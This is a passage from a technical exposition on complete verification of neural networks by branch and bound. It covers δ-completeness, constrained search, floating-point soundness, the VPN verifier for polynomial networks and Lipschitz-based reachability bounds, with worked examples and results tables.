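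The size of ε is also hard to interpret. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 multiplies every margin by 1,000 but changes none of the classifications. A tolerance of 0.01 may therefore be strict for one network and loose for another.

### δ-completeness in Charon

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) builds a tolerance into a verifier called Charon. On each region, Charon uses projected gradient descent to search for a point x* with a low margin. If that point is not a counterexample, Charon computes an enclosure of the network's possible outputs on the region. If the enclosure doesn't prove the property, Charon splits the region.

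Without a tolerance, Charon would stop with a counterexample only when g(x*) ≤ 0. Anderson and colleagues observe that this version may never terminate, because gradient descent can miss the lowest point even in a tiny region. They replace the test with g(x*) ≤ δ for some δ > 0, and prove termination under two assumptions:

1. There is a number λ < 1 such that each split produces two pieces whose diameters are less than λ times the diameter of the original region.
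2. There is a constant K such that the enclosure of the outputs has a diameter less than K times the diameter of the input region.

The proof bounds the depth of the search. If the original input region has diameter D, a region at depth k has a diameter below λᵏD, so its output enclosure has a diameter below KλᵏD. Once the enclosure's diameter is less than δ/2, every score in it differs from the corresponding score at x* by less than δ/2. If g(x*) > δ, the correct class therefore has the highest score everywhere in the enclosure, and Charon certifies the region. If g(x*) ≤ δ, Charon stops and returns x*. Neither case leads to another split, so the tree has a maximum depth and Charon terminates regardless of the order in which it processes the regions.

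The second assumption holds for interval arithmetic, among other methods. The first can fail even when every cut is made away from the region's boundary, although Anderson and colleagues write that cutting this way makes it easy to enforce. On a box with sides 1 and h, halving the short side hardly changes the diameter when h is small, so no single λ covers every such cut. Halving the longest side does satisfy the assumption. In d dimensions it multiplies the diameter by at most √(1 − 3/(4d)), which is about 0.92 for 5 inputs and 0.9995 for the 784 pixels of a small image.

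The same assumptions also limit how the version without δ can fail. Suppose it produces an endless chain of regions that shrink to a point z̄. Charon certifies none of them, so g(z̄) ≤ 0. Every point that gradient descent returns has a positive margin, so g(z̄) ≥ 0 by continuity. The algorithm can therefore run forever only if its regions shrink to a point where the margin is exactly zero.

A *δ-counterexample* is a point x in the input region at which the correct class beats some rival by at most δ. Charon is *δ-complete*, meaning that it either verifies the property or returns a δ-counterexample. The term comes from *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012). There, a returned solution means that the formula is satisfiable or would be if its numerical terms were changed by at most δ.

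Charon's two answers therefore differ in strength. "Verified" means that the property holds exactly. A δ-counterexample proves only that g* ≤ δ. Lowering the correct class's score by δ everywhere would make the point a real counterexample, but the original network may have none. The tolerance applies to scores, so the point need not be close to a misclassified input.

In the one-variable example with c = 0.01, the property is true. With δ = 0.02, however, a search that evaluates midpoints would stop at z = 127/128, where g is about 0.018, and return that point as a counterexample. One more halving would have certified the interval. A δ below 0.01 would have avoided the false alarm, but choosing it requires knowing how large the minimum is. A user can check a returned point by computing its margin. If the margin is zero or negative, the counterexample is real.

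### Asymptotically complete and complete methods

In optimisation, "complete" already allows for a tolerance. Neumaier, in *Complete search for constrained global optimization*, calls a method *asymptotically complete* if, like random restarts, it eventually finds a global minimiser but provides no way to tell when it has. A *complete* method establishes in finite time that it has found an approximate global minimiser within prescribed tolerances, assuming exact calculation.

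Evaluating g on finer and finer grids is asymptotically complete. Because g is continuous, the smallest value found converges to g*, so the method eventually finds a counterexample whenever g* < 0. It can never prove a true property, because g might be lower between the grid points. Branch-and-bound also computes L_k, a lower bound on g over the whole domain, and under the two convergence conditions it is complete in Neumaier's sense. However, it may never settle a property whose minimum margin is exactly zero, so it is not complete in the sense used for verifiers.

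### Upper bounds when constraints restrict the inputs

Upper bounds converge easily on a box because every point in it is an allowed input. Suppose the inputs must also satisfy a nonlinear constraint h(z) ≤ 0, for instance because only some combinations of sensor readings are physically possible. Then only points that satisfy the constraint give upper bounds. Kirst and Füllner (2025), in *On the use of restriction of the right-hand side*, point out that finding even one such point is NP-hard in general.

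The lower bounds can still converge, so a search can still prove a property with a positive minimum. But it may miss a counterexample forever. Take

g(x, y) = x + y − 0.01

on the unit square, and allow only inputs with y ≤ x/4. The minimum is −0.01, at the corner (0, 0). Best-first search always splits the box at that corner, because its lower bound is the smallest. If the search halves the longest side each time, the midpoints of all the resulting boxes lie above the line y = x/4. It never evaluates an allowed input, although there are allowed inputs with negative margins arbitrarily close to the corner.

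Many solvers accept points that almost satisfy the constraints. According to Domes and Neumaier, the solver BARON stops at such a point even if no point nearby satisfies the constraints exactly. The answer can then be badly wrong. For example, the constraint 10⁻⁶(1 − 2z) ≤ 0 means z ≥ 1/2, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ every z in [0, 1] passes. The smallest value of g found is then no longer an upper bound on the true minimum, and a reported counterexample may be an input that the specification excludes.

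Kirst and Füllner tighten the constraint instead. Their algorithm alternates between two ways of choosing a box to split. In ordinary steps it chooses the box with the smallest lower bound on g. In the other steps it uses the same rule, but considers only boxes where the lower bound on h is at most −δ. It reduces δ whenever it finds an allowed point or runs out of such boxes.

In the example, suppose δ starts at 1/16 and the search cuts x first when the sides are equal. The tightened steps exclude corner boxes that extend less than 1/4 in the x direction, which moves the search to the right. At the tenth step, the search evaluates its first allowed point, (7/32, 1/32). Later steps with smaller δ find allowed points closer to the corner, where g is negative.

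The method works because a chain of boxes chosen in the tightened steps shrinks to a point with h ≤ −δ. By continuity, every point of a small enough box in the chain satisfies h < 0, so any evaluation there is valid. For the upper bounds to converge to the right value, every neighbourhood of every minimiser must contain a point with h < 0. Kirst and Füllner then apply the theorem of Horst and Tuy to the lower bounds. The ordinary steps make the selection bound improving, and the convergence of the upper bounds helps establish consistency.

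In *The improvement function in branch-and-bound methods for complete global optimization*, Schwarze, Stein and colleagues (2025) move the constraint into the objective. For a candidate point s, they minimise max{h(z), g(z) − g(s)} over the whole box. A negative minimum means that some allowed point has a lower value of g than s. Their regularity condition is weaker, because points with h < 0 need to approach only one minimiser.

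A yes-or-no verifier can use a simpler version of the same idea. The property holds for all allowed inputs exactly when max{h(z), g(z)} > 0 on the whole box, because every input then either breaks the constraint or has a positive margin. This function is continuous on the box, so the theorem applies without further assumptions. In the example above, its minimum is −0.002, at (0.008, 0), so a search with suitable bounds finds a counterexample in finitely many steps.

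With this reformulation, the zero case covers more problems. If the only counterexamples lie on the boundary of the allowed set, the minimum of the new function is exactly zero. The minimum is also zero for every false property with an equality constraint e(z) = 0, because max{|e(z)|, g(z)} can't be negative. For equality constraints, Kirst and Füllner cite a convergent method based on Miranda's theorem, which can prove that a box contains a solution without locating it.

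### Finite precision

The convergence theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. This undermines both parts of consistency.

Consistency first requires that the search can split every open region. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so after 24 halvings of [0, 1] the interval beside z = 1 has no machine number between its endpoints. Its midpoint rounds to 1, so one of the two "halves" is the whole interval again. The search must either repeat this split forever or give up on the region. In the one-variable example, the lower bound there is c − 2⁻²⁴, so splitting in this format cannot prove a true property with c below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The 64-bit format lowers this limit to about 10⁻¹⁶ but does not remove it.

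Rounding can also make a lower bound invalid. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes a bound as

1.01 − (1 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004).

Each addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, so the computed bound is 0.01. The exact value is −0.002. A verifier would discard the region even though it might contain a counterexample.

*Outward rounding* prevents this by rounding the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. In the example, the sum in brackets rounds up to 1.01, then 1.02, then 1.03, and the bound becomes −0.02, which is valid but looser than the exact value. The slack from rounding remains however small the region is, so the gap between the bounds may stop shrinking before it reaches zero. A search with outward rounding is therefore sound, but it may fail to decide a property with a very small margin.

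Such errors occur in established software. Neumaier reports that in 2002 the commercial solver CPLEX 8.0 declared an integer programme with 20 variables infeasible, although it had the solution (1, 2, 1, 2, …, 1, 2). Of the other six solvers tested, only one solved it correctly. For linear programmes, which verifiers use to compute bounds from relaxations, there is an inexpensive safeguard. Suppose the aim is to minimise cᵀx, where x and Ax lie in known boxes. For any vector λ, with r = Aᵀλ − c,

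cᵀx = λᵀ(Ax) − rᵀx.

Evaluating the right-hand side in interval arithmetic with outward rounding gives a valid lower bound. The solver can compute λ in ordinary floating point, because a poor λ only loosens the bound.

Kearfott (2010), in *Interval Computations, Rigor and Non-Rigor in Deterministic Continuous Global Optimization*, notes that rigorous solvers have usually been slower than similar solvers that ignore rounding. But a verifier only needs to prove that a function stays above a given value, which is significantly easier for rigorous solvers than enclosing all of the function's minimisers.

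Even a verifier that uses exact arithmetic may certify a property that the deployed network lacks, because the network also rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact rational arithmetic and found pairs of inputs that contradicted its certificates for three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. The certified distances were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a search at the usual distances found no such pairs. But someone who controls a network's weights can amplify its rounding errors until certificates for ordinary test images at the usual distances are false.

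Interval rules can fail for a rounded network too. The SoftSign activation function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit implementation sometimes does. Evaluating that implementation at the two ends of an interval may therefore miss its smallest or largest computed value.

Murray addresses this by bounding how far the rounded outputs can differ from the exact ones over the whole set of inputs. If rounding changes the margin by at most η, proving g > η in exact arithmetic shows that the rounded margin is positive. This certifies fewer inputs, but the reduction was small on every model tested except the one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

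## Polynomial networks: a verifier that meets both conditions

Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced the verifier VPN (Verification of Polynomial Networks) in 2022 and proved its convergence by applying the theorem of Horst and Tuy directly. VPN always picks the box with the smallest lower bound, splits it at the midpoint of its widest side, and bounds g from below by a convex function. If every computation were exact, this search would meet both conditions of the theorem. The published program differs from the proof in a few places, and its running times depend heavily on the degree of the network.

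### Networks built from products

A polynomial network has no activation functions. Its nonlinearity comes from multiplying vectors coordinate by coordinate, an operation written ∗ below. With an input z of d coordinates and hidden vectors of k coordinates, the network computes

x⁽¹⁾ = W₁ᵀz,

x⁽ⁿ⁾ = (Wₙᵀz) ∗ x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ + x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ for n = 2, …, N,

f(z) = Cx⁽ᴺ⁾ + β.

Each step multiplies the previous hidden vector by a linear function of the input, so the scores are polynomials of degree at most N. The number of parameters needed to store every coefficient of such a polynomial grows exponentially with the degree, but in this factorised form it grows only linearly.

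The function z − z² + 0.05 from the earlier sections is a polynomial network of degree 2. With one input, one hidden coordinate and the weights W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, the recursion gives x⁽²⁾ = −z·z + z = z − z², and the output layer adds 0.05. A third step with W₃ = −2 gives x⁽³⁾ = z(1 − z)(1 − 2z), the second example below.

The margin g is a difference of two scores, so it is also a polynomial, with first and second derivatives everywhere. VPN uses the second derivatives to build its lower bound.

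### Cancelling negative curvature

Minimising g on a box is hard because g can have several valleys. A convex function has no such problem: any local minimum is a global one, and gradient descent finds it. α-convexification, which Claire Adjiman and Christodoulos Floudas published in 1996, turns g into a convex function that never exceeds it. On the box where coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, define

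g_α(z) = g(z) + α Σᵢ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ), with α ≥ 0.

Inside the box, zᵢ − lᵢ is at least zero and zᵢ − uᵢ is at most zero, so the added sum is never positive. So g_α ≤ g on the whole box, and the minimum of g_α there is a lower bound on g. The two functions are equal at the corners, where every product is zero.

The added term also bends the function upwards. The curvature of g at z is described by its Hessian H(z), the matrix of second derivatives, and g is convex on the box if H(z) has no negative eigenvalue there. The added term has the Hessian 2αI, so it raises every eigenvalue by 2α. The function g_α is therefore convex if

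α ≥ max{0, −½ λ_min},

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue that H(z) takes anywhere in the box.

For g(z) = z − z² + 0.05 on [0, 1], the second derivative is −2 everywhere, so α = 1 is enough. The result is

g_α(z) = z − z² + 0.05 + z(z − 1) = 0.05.

The convex function is a constant equal to the true minimum, so the first bound proves the property, whereas interval arithmetic on z − z² needed 8 splits. This comparison overstates the advantage of α-convexification, because VPN's interval rules use the recursion in the factored form z(1 − z), which also gives a bound of 0.05 without splitting.

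The cubic example shows the difference between the methods more clearly. Let g(z) = z(1 − z)(1 − 2z) + 0.15 on [0, 1], which has a minimum of about 0.054 near z = 0.79. Its second derivative, 12z − 6, has its minimum of −6 at z = 0, so α = 3. The table gives the lower bounds when the search keeps α = 3 on every piece.

| Interval | Interval arithmetic | α-convexification | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
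| [0, 1] | −0.850 | −0.620 | 0.054 |
| [0, 1/2] | 0.150 | 0.054 | 0.150 |
| [1/2, 1] | −0.350 | −0.132 | 0.054 |
| [1/2, 3/4] | −0.038 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| [3/4, 1] | −0.100 | 0.015 | 0.054 |

α-convexification proves the property after two splits. Interval arithmetic gives the better bound on [0, 1/2] but needs five splits in all. A search that recomputed α on each piece would need only one, because 12z − 6 is never negative on [1/2, 1]. There α = 0 suffices and the bound is exact.

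### How VPN computes α

Finding the smallest eigenvalue of H(z) over a whole box is itself a hard optimisation problem, so VPN computes a bound on it. Differentiating the recursion twice gives a recursion for the Hessian, and interval arithmetic carried through that recursion gives an interval [Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ] for every entry. Let M be the matrix of midpoints and R the matrix of half-widths. VPN uses the matrix

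Q = M − diag(R1),

which subtracts from each diagonal entry of M the sum of the half-widths in its row.

No Hessian in the box has an eigenvalue below the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Let H be any Hessian in the box. The off-diagonal entries of H − Q are at most Rᵢⱼ in absolute value, and its i-th diagonal entry is at least the sum of Rᵢⱼ over j ≠ i. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalue, so adding H − Q to Q cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue.

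VPN then estimates the spectral radius ρ of Q, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and sets α = ρ/2. Since the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least −ρ, this α is large enough. It can be larger than necessary, because ρ may be the value of a positive eigenvalue, which needs no correction.

VPN estimates ρ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by Q and rescales the result to length 1. The vector turns towards the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalue, and the factor by which Q stretches it approaches ρ. Images in the STL10 data set have 96 × 96 pixels in three colours, so d = 27,648 and Q has about 760 million entries. VPN doesn't need to store these entries, because the recursion expresses the Hessian bounds as sums of products of two vectors. This lets VPN compute Q times a vector in time proportional to N·d·k.

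Another version uses a separate αᵢ for each coordinate. It takes the lower bound on the diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ and subtracts a weighted sum of the largest possible absolute values of the other entries in row i. It then sets αᵢ to minus half the result, or to zero if the result is positive. In experiments on MNIST images of handwritten digits, the single α gave tighter bounds than the separate αᵢ for networks of degree below 5.

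At degree 2, the Hessian of g is constant, so the intervals for its entries have width zero and Q equals the true Hessian. At degree N, the entries are polynomials of degree up to N − 2 in the inputs, and each additional recursion step can widen their intervals. VPN's bounds are therefore tightest for low-degree networks.

### The convergence proof

VPN always selects the region with the smallest lower bound, so its selection is bound improving by definition. To prove consistency, Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that repeatedly halving the widest side shrinks every infinite sequence of nested boxes to a point, and that the gap between the upper and lower bounds on those boxes then goes to zero. They prove this for both α-convexification and interval arithmetic, so by Horst and Tuy's theorem the search converges with either bound.

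The argument about shrinking boxes has the gap described earlier, but we can fix it by counting cuts. Any d consecutive cuts along a chain at least halve the widest side, so if every side of the original box has length at most w, every side has length at most w/2^q after qd cuts.

The theorem also needs monotone bounds, which the published proof does not cover. VPN's bounds are monotone because it computes α once for each verification problem and keeps it fixed. Moving lᵢ or uᵢ inwards brings it closer to any point that stays in the box, so (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ) moves closer to zero and g_α rises. Minimising a higher function over a smaller box can't give a lower result.

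Recomputing α = ρ/2 on every box could break this property. In the cubic example, the second derivative ranges over [0, 6] on [1/2, 1], so Q = 0, α = 0 and the bound is 0.054. On [3/4, 1] it ranges over [3, 6], so Q = 3, α = 1.5 and the bound falls to 0.036, although g is convex there and needs no correction. A search can recompute α safely by keeping the parent's value whenever the new one is larger, since an α that makes g convex on a box also makes it convex on every box inside it.

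The size of the gap follows from the formula for g_α. Let z′ be the point where g_α is smallest. Then g(z′) is at least the minimum of g on the box, so the lower bound falls short of that minimum by at most

g(z′) − g_α(z′) = α Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − z′ᵢ) ≤ α Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ)²/4.

The last step holds because each product is largest at the midpoint of its side. Nerantzis and Adjiman point out that this shortfall shrinks quadratically even if α never improves as the search subdivides the box, as in VPN. Halving every side divides the limit on the gap by four, whereas with interval arithmetic it typically only halves the gap.

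They relate this property to the *cluster problem*, in which a search produces many small boxes around a minimiser and cannot discard them. Suppose g rises like c·r² at distance r from the minimiser, and the search has reached boxes of width w. If the lower bound falls short by about Kw, boxes remain out to a distance of about √(Kw/c). Their number is then of order (K/(cw))^(d/2), which grows without limit as w shrinks. If the shortfall is Kw², boxes remain only out to a distance proportional to w, and their number stays near (K/c)^(d/2) as w shrinks, though this can be very large when d is large.

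The same formula also bounds the depth of the search, which the theorem alone does not do. After qd cuts along any chain, the gap is at most αdw²/4^(q+1). If g* > 0, the search certifies every box for which this bound is below g*, regardless of the order in which it processes the boxes. In the cubic example, α = 3, d = 1, w = 1 and g* ≈ 0.054. For q = 2 the bound is 3/64 ≈ 0.047, so no interval at depth 2 can remain open. The table shows that the search does need two levels.

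Images can require deep branches. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it takes up to 784 cuts along a single branch to halve every side and divide this limit by four.

### Where the program departs from the proof

The proof assumes that VPN minimises g_α exactly, that α is large enough and that the search continues until the bounds meet. The published pseudocode guarantees none of these. Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not discuss the differences, and the analysis here is separate from their proof.

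VPN minimises g_α by projected gradient descent and records the final value as the lower bound. After finitely many steps, that value may still be above the minimum of g_α, and possibly above the minimum of g as well. If 0.09 replaces 0.15 in the cubic example, the property is false, because g is about −0.006 near z = 0.79. On [3/4, 1], with α = 3, g_α equals 0.09 at z = 1 but has a minimum of about −0.045. If the descent stopped at z = 1, VPN would record a bound of 0.09 and discard an interval that contains a counterexample. VPN also runs gradient descent on g itself, which would probably find the counterexample, but the lower bound must be sound even when that search fails.

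The repair costs one more gradient. A convex function lies above each of its tangents, so for any point z in the box,

min g_α ≥ g_α(z) + Σᵢ min{sᵢ(lᵢ − z­ᵢ), sᵢ(uᵢ − zᵢ)},

where sᵢ is the slope of g_α at z in coordinate i. The right-hand side is valid wherever the descent stops, and it tends to the true minimum as the descent converges. In the example, the slope at z = 1 is 1.75, so the bound is 0.09 − 1.75 × 0.25 ≈ −0.35, and the program would keep the interval.

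Other verifiers avoid the problem by using gradient descent only for upper bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a search for a function's minimum that uses gradient descent to find feasible points on each box and certified bound propagation to compute lower bounds.

The power iteration errs in the unsafe direction, by underestimating the spectral radius. A symmetric matrix with spectral radius ρ never stretches a vector by more than a factor of ρ, so every intermediate estimate is at most ρ. VPN stops when the vector moves by less than 10⁻⁶ between rounds. If the starting vector has almost no component along the dominant eigenvector, the iteration can meet this test while the vector is still close to a different eigenvector. Suppose Q has the eigenvalues −2 and 1, and the vector starts within 10⁻⁸ of the eigenvector for 1. The first round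 hardly moves it, so VPN would stop and set α to about 0.5 instead of 1.

If α is too small, g_α still lies below g but may not be convex, and gradient descent may then stop in a local minimum that is too high to be a valid bound. Starting power iteration from a random vector makes this unlikely, and the excess in Q and ρ often leaves some room for error. The largest sum of absolute values in any row of Q is never less than ρ, so using it instead of the estimate of ρ would remove the risk but loosen the bound. The version with a separate αᵢ for each coordinate doesn't use power iteration.

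The stopping rule can also cause errors. VPN adapts its main loop from Bunel and colleagues and stops when the global bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other. If the upper bound is positive at that point, VPN reports "verified". Suppose the true minimum is −2 × 10⁻⁷, the lower bound is −4 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper bound is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The bounds differ by 9 × 10⁻⁷, so the program stops and certifies a false property. The loop also keeps only boxes whose lower bound is strictly negative, so it discards a box with a bound of exactly zero, although g may be zero somewhere in it. To be sound, the program would have to report "verified" only when every discarded box had a positive lower bound, and "unknown" if it stopped early for any other reason.

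### What VPN could verify in 2022

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested VPN on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST, CIFAR10 and, in most experiments, STL10. For each correctly classified image, VPN checked the rival classes one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one. Each check had a 60-second limit unless stated otherwise and ran on a machine with one 32 GB V100 GPU.

One experiment compared VPN with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can find the global minimum of a quadratic function. The networks had 16 hidden coordinates and were limited to degree 2 because Gurobi could not handle higher degrees. On MNIST with ε = 0.00725, both verified 924 images and found counterexamples for 37. VPN took 1.76 seconds and Gurobi took 16.6. On CIFAR10 with ε = 1/255, both verified 277 images and found counterexamples for 183. VPN took 1.0 seconds and Gurobi took 250. On STL10, Gurobi ran out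 of memory.

Gurobi did better on the hardest cases. On MNIST with ε = 0.06, VPN ran out of time on 16 images, while Gurobi settled all of them. In every setting that both programs could run, VPN's timeouts account exactly for the difference between its counts and Gurobi's. The totals therefore show no sign that the errors described above led VPN to certify a false property, although they can't rule out errors that cancel.

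A second experiment compared three lower bounds in the same search, with a limit of 120 seconds. Two were interval arithmetic and α-convexification. The third was DeepT-Fast, a 2021 method that encloses the possible values in zonotopes, symmetric shapes that represent some dependencies between quantities. The table gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly and the search proved robust. The last column gives the upper limit on this percentage, based on the counterexamples found.

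| Data set | Degree | ε | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | α-convexification | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 0.015 | 0.0 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.026 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | 1/255 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 1/255 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 2/255 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
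| STL10 | 4 | 1/255 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

Interval arithmetic verified no images on any of these networks, although the convergence proof covers both it and α-convexification. With enough time it would prove every property that has a positive minimum, but in two minutes it cannot make enough cuts to narrow hundreds or thousands of input intervals. α-convexification came close to the upper limit in most rows, but it was slow. On STL10 it took an average of 2,481 seconds, so the experiment covered only the first 360 images.

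The results were much worse at higher degrees. To compare VPN with β-CROWN, a leading verifier for ReLU networks, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained polynomial networks with about as many parameters as the ReLU networks in a standard benchmark. They matched the degree to the number of ReLU layers and used the same values of ε.

| Polynomial network on MNIST | Verified (%) | Upper limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
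| degree 5, 30 hidden coordinates | 24.7 | 81.1 |
| degree 5, 81 hidden coordinates | 88.0 | 91.1 |
| degree 8, 24 hidden coordinates | 0.0 | 80.2 |
| degree 8, 70 hidden coordinates | 0.6 | 91.6 |

On the corresponding ReLU networks, β-CROWN verified 62.0% to 77.4% of images, with upper limits of 82.0% to 91.1%. The two verifiers ran on different networks, so we can't rank them by these numbers, but the numbers do show that VPN's bounds fail at degree 8. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute this to errors in interval arithmetic that accumulate across layers. VPN also computes α on the original box, where the intervals are widest, and never lowers it, so if α is a thousand times too large there, the limit on the gap is a thousand times too large on every smaller box.

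The number of inputs also affects how many images VPN can verify. For networks of degree 4 trained on STL10, VPN verified 4.8% of full-size images at ε = 1/255, against an upper limit of 10.6%. When the images were reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, it verified 17.9%, against a limit of 18.0%. The networks for the smaller images were slightly less accurate but more robust, so the gain comes partly from the networks and partly from the easier search.

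### Polynomial and smooth networks since 2022

Later work has looked for tighter bounds by changing the form of the polynomial. *RampoNN* (2025) describes DeepBern-Nets, in which each neuron applies a polynomial with learned coefficients, written in the Bernstein basis. On an interval, a polynomial in this form lies between its smallest and largest coefficients. For example, z − z² has the Bernstein coefficients 0, 1/2 and 0 on [0, 1], which gives a lower bound of 0, its exact minimum. According to *RampoNN*, bounds are tighter and faster to compute with these activations than with conventional ones, even in networks with millions of parameters.

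*BernBRS* (2026) uses the same property to enclose an activation between two parallel lines. It subtracts a line of any chosen slope from the polynomial, then adds the smallest and largest coefficients of the difference to that line to get the lower and upper lines. The enclosure is always valid but can be loose for activations that both rise and fall.

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) measures the distance from an input to the nearest point where two classes tie, without using boxes. For a polynomial network, that point satisfies a system of d + 1 polynomial equations. *Homotopy continuation* starts from a simpler system with known solutions, gradually deforms it into the required one, and tracks each solution as the system changes. If the nearest real solution is farther away than ε, the network is robust within ε of the input.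 Distance here is Euclidean rather than the largest change in any pixel.

The method finds every isolated solution, so it needs no convergence theorem for a search over boxes. That guarantee doesn't cover solutions that form a continuous set. This happens, for example, when two classes tie on a circle centred at the input. The amount of computation depends on the number of complex solutions to follow. Alexandr and colleagues derive formulas for this number for several architectures, but the general upper bound grows exponentially with the number of variables.

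α-convexification requires only second derivatives, so in principle VPN's search also applies to other smooth networks, provided that someone can bound their Hessians. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) covers a wider class by splitting neurons instead of inputs. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, keep the input splits and approximate the whole network around the centre of each box by its value, gradient and Hessian there. They bound the error of this approximation by a constant that limits how fast the Hessian can change, and the error shrinks with the cube of the box size. Their final bound maximises the gradient and Hessian terms separately, so its own gap still shrinks only quadratically in general.

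They tested the method on a neural network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons that controls a simulated quadrotor. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search needed about 120,000 branches, compared with 908,000 when it used a bound based only on the gradient and a limit on the gradient's rate of change. The running time fell from 320 to 109 seconds. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search needed 435,000 branches instead of 1.6 million, but the time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds because each bound took longer to compute.

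## Lipschitz bounds and the cost of splitting the input

VPN's lower bound requires second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks wherever a neuron switches on or off. A simpler bound requires only a limit on the network's slope and works with almost any activation function. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses such a bound for *reachability analysis*, which encloses all the states that a system controlled by a neural network can reach.

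Their systems are linear apart from the controller f, so the state x moves to Ax + Bf(x) at each time step. For any direction c, the minimum of

g(x) = cᵀ(Ax + Bf(x))

over the current set of states gives one face of a box around the next set. A system with n state variables has 2n faces, and the method runs one branch-and-bound search for each. It also rotates the boxes to fit simulated trajectories, because a box that lies askew to the true set encloses many states that the system never reaches.

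### The value at the centre, minus a slope term

A number K is a *Lipschitz constant* of g on a region if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖

for all x and y in the region, where ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance. In other words, g never changes faster than K per unit of distance.

Let S be a box with centre p, and let diam(S) be the length of its diagonal. No point of S is farther than half the diagonal from p, so g can't fall below g(p) by more than K times that distance. This gives the two bounds

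U(S) = g(p), L(S) = g(p) − (K/2)·diam(S).

A Lipschitz constant K that is valid on the starting box is also valid on every piece of it, so the search computes K once and then evaluates the network only once for each new box.

A smaller valid Lipschitz constant K gives a tighter bound. The small ReLU network from the first section has g = 5 − |x₁ + x₂| on the square from −2 to 2. Its smallest Lipschitz constant is √2, its value at the centre is 5 and half the diagonal is 2√2, so the lower bound is 5 − √2 · 2√2 = 1, which is the exact minimum. A quick way to get a valid constant is to multiply together the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Here that gives 2√2, which lowers the bound to 5 − 8 = −3, no better than interval arithmetic. Entesari and colleagues get a sharper constant from LipSDP, which solves an optimisation problem over matrices built from the weights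 and the range of slopes of the activation function.

A Lipschitz constant K that is larger than necessary also leads to more splits. For g(z) = z − z² + 0.05 on [0, 1], the steepest slope is 1, so the smallest valid K is 1. The search proves g > 0 after 3 splits with K = 1 and after 7 with K = 2.

In more than one dimension, these bounds are not monotone, so splitting a box can make the lower bound worse. Take g(x, y) = x on the unit square, with K = 1. The lower bound is the centre value minus half the diagonal, or 0.5 − 0.707 = −0.207. On the left half of the square, the centre value falls to 0.25 but half the diagonal shrinks only to 0.559, so the bound drops to −0.309. Entesari and colleagues give a refined bound that is never lower than the parent's, the same repair Csendes uses for interval methods.

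### Conditions R1 and R2

To prove convergence, Entesari and colleagues don't use the theorem of Horst and Tuy. They check two conditions that go back to Balakrishnan, Boyd and Balemi (1991), in *Branch and Bound Algorithm for Computing the Minimum Stability Degree*. That paper concerns linear systems with uncertain parameters, and its search finds the parameter values for which disturbances die out most slowly. The conditions are:

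- **R1.** On every box S, L(S) ≤ min g ≤ U(S).
- **R2.** For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that U(S) − L(S) ≤ ε on every box S of size at most δ.

Balakrishnan and colleagues measure a box's size by half its longest side, and *ReachLipBnB* measures it by the diameter. In a fixed dimension, one is small exactly when the other is.

The Lipschitz bounds satisfy R1 by construction. For R2, the gap is

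U(S) − L(S) = (K/2)·diam(S),

which is at most ε whenever diam(S) ≤ 2ε/K. So δ = 2ε/K works.

R2 is a *uniform* condition because the same δ must work for every box. Consistency is weaker. In the earlier example where every split leaves one piece with a very poor bound, the bounds are consistent but violate R2 because arbitrarily small boxes have large gaps.

Conversely, R1 and R2 imply consistency if the subdivision is exhaustive. The boxes S_q of an endless chain then shrink to a point, so their diameters eventually fall below any δ, and by R2 the gap U(S_q) − L(S_q) goes to zero. This is the branch version of consistency, which implies the global one. *ReachLipBnB* halves the longest side of each box it splits, so its subdivision is exhaustive. It splits up to 512 boxes at a time, starting from the smallest lower bound, so its selection is bound improving. Horst and Tuy's theorem therefore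 also applies, given the repair that makes the bounds monotone.

### A step bound from counting volume

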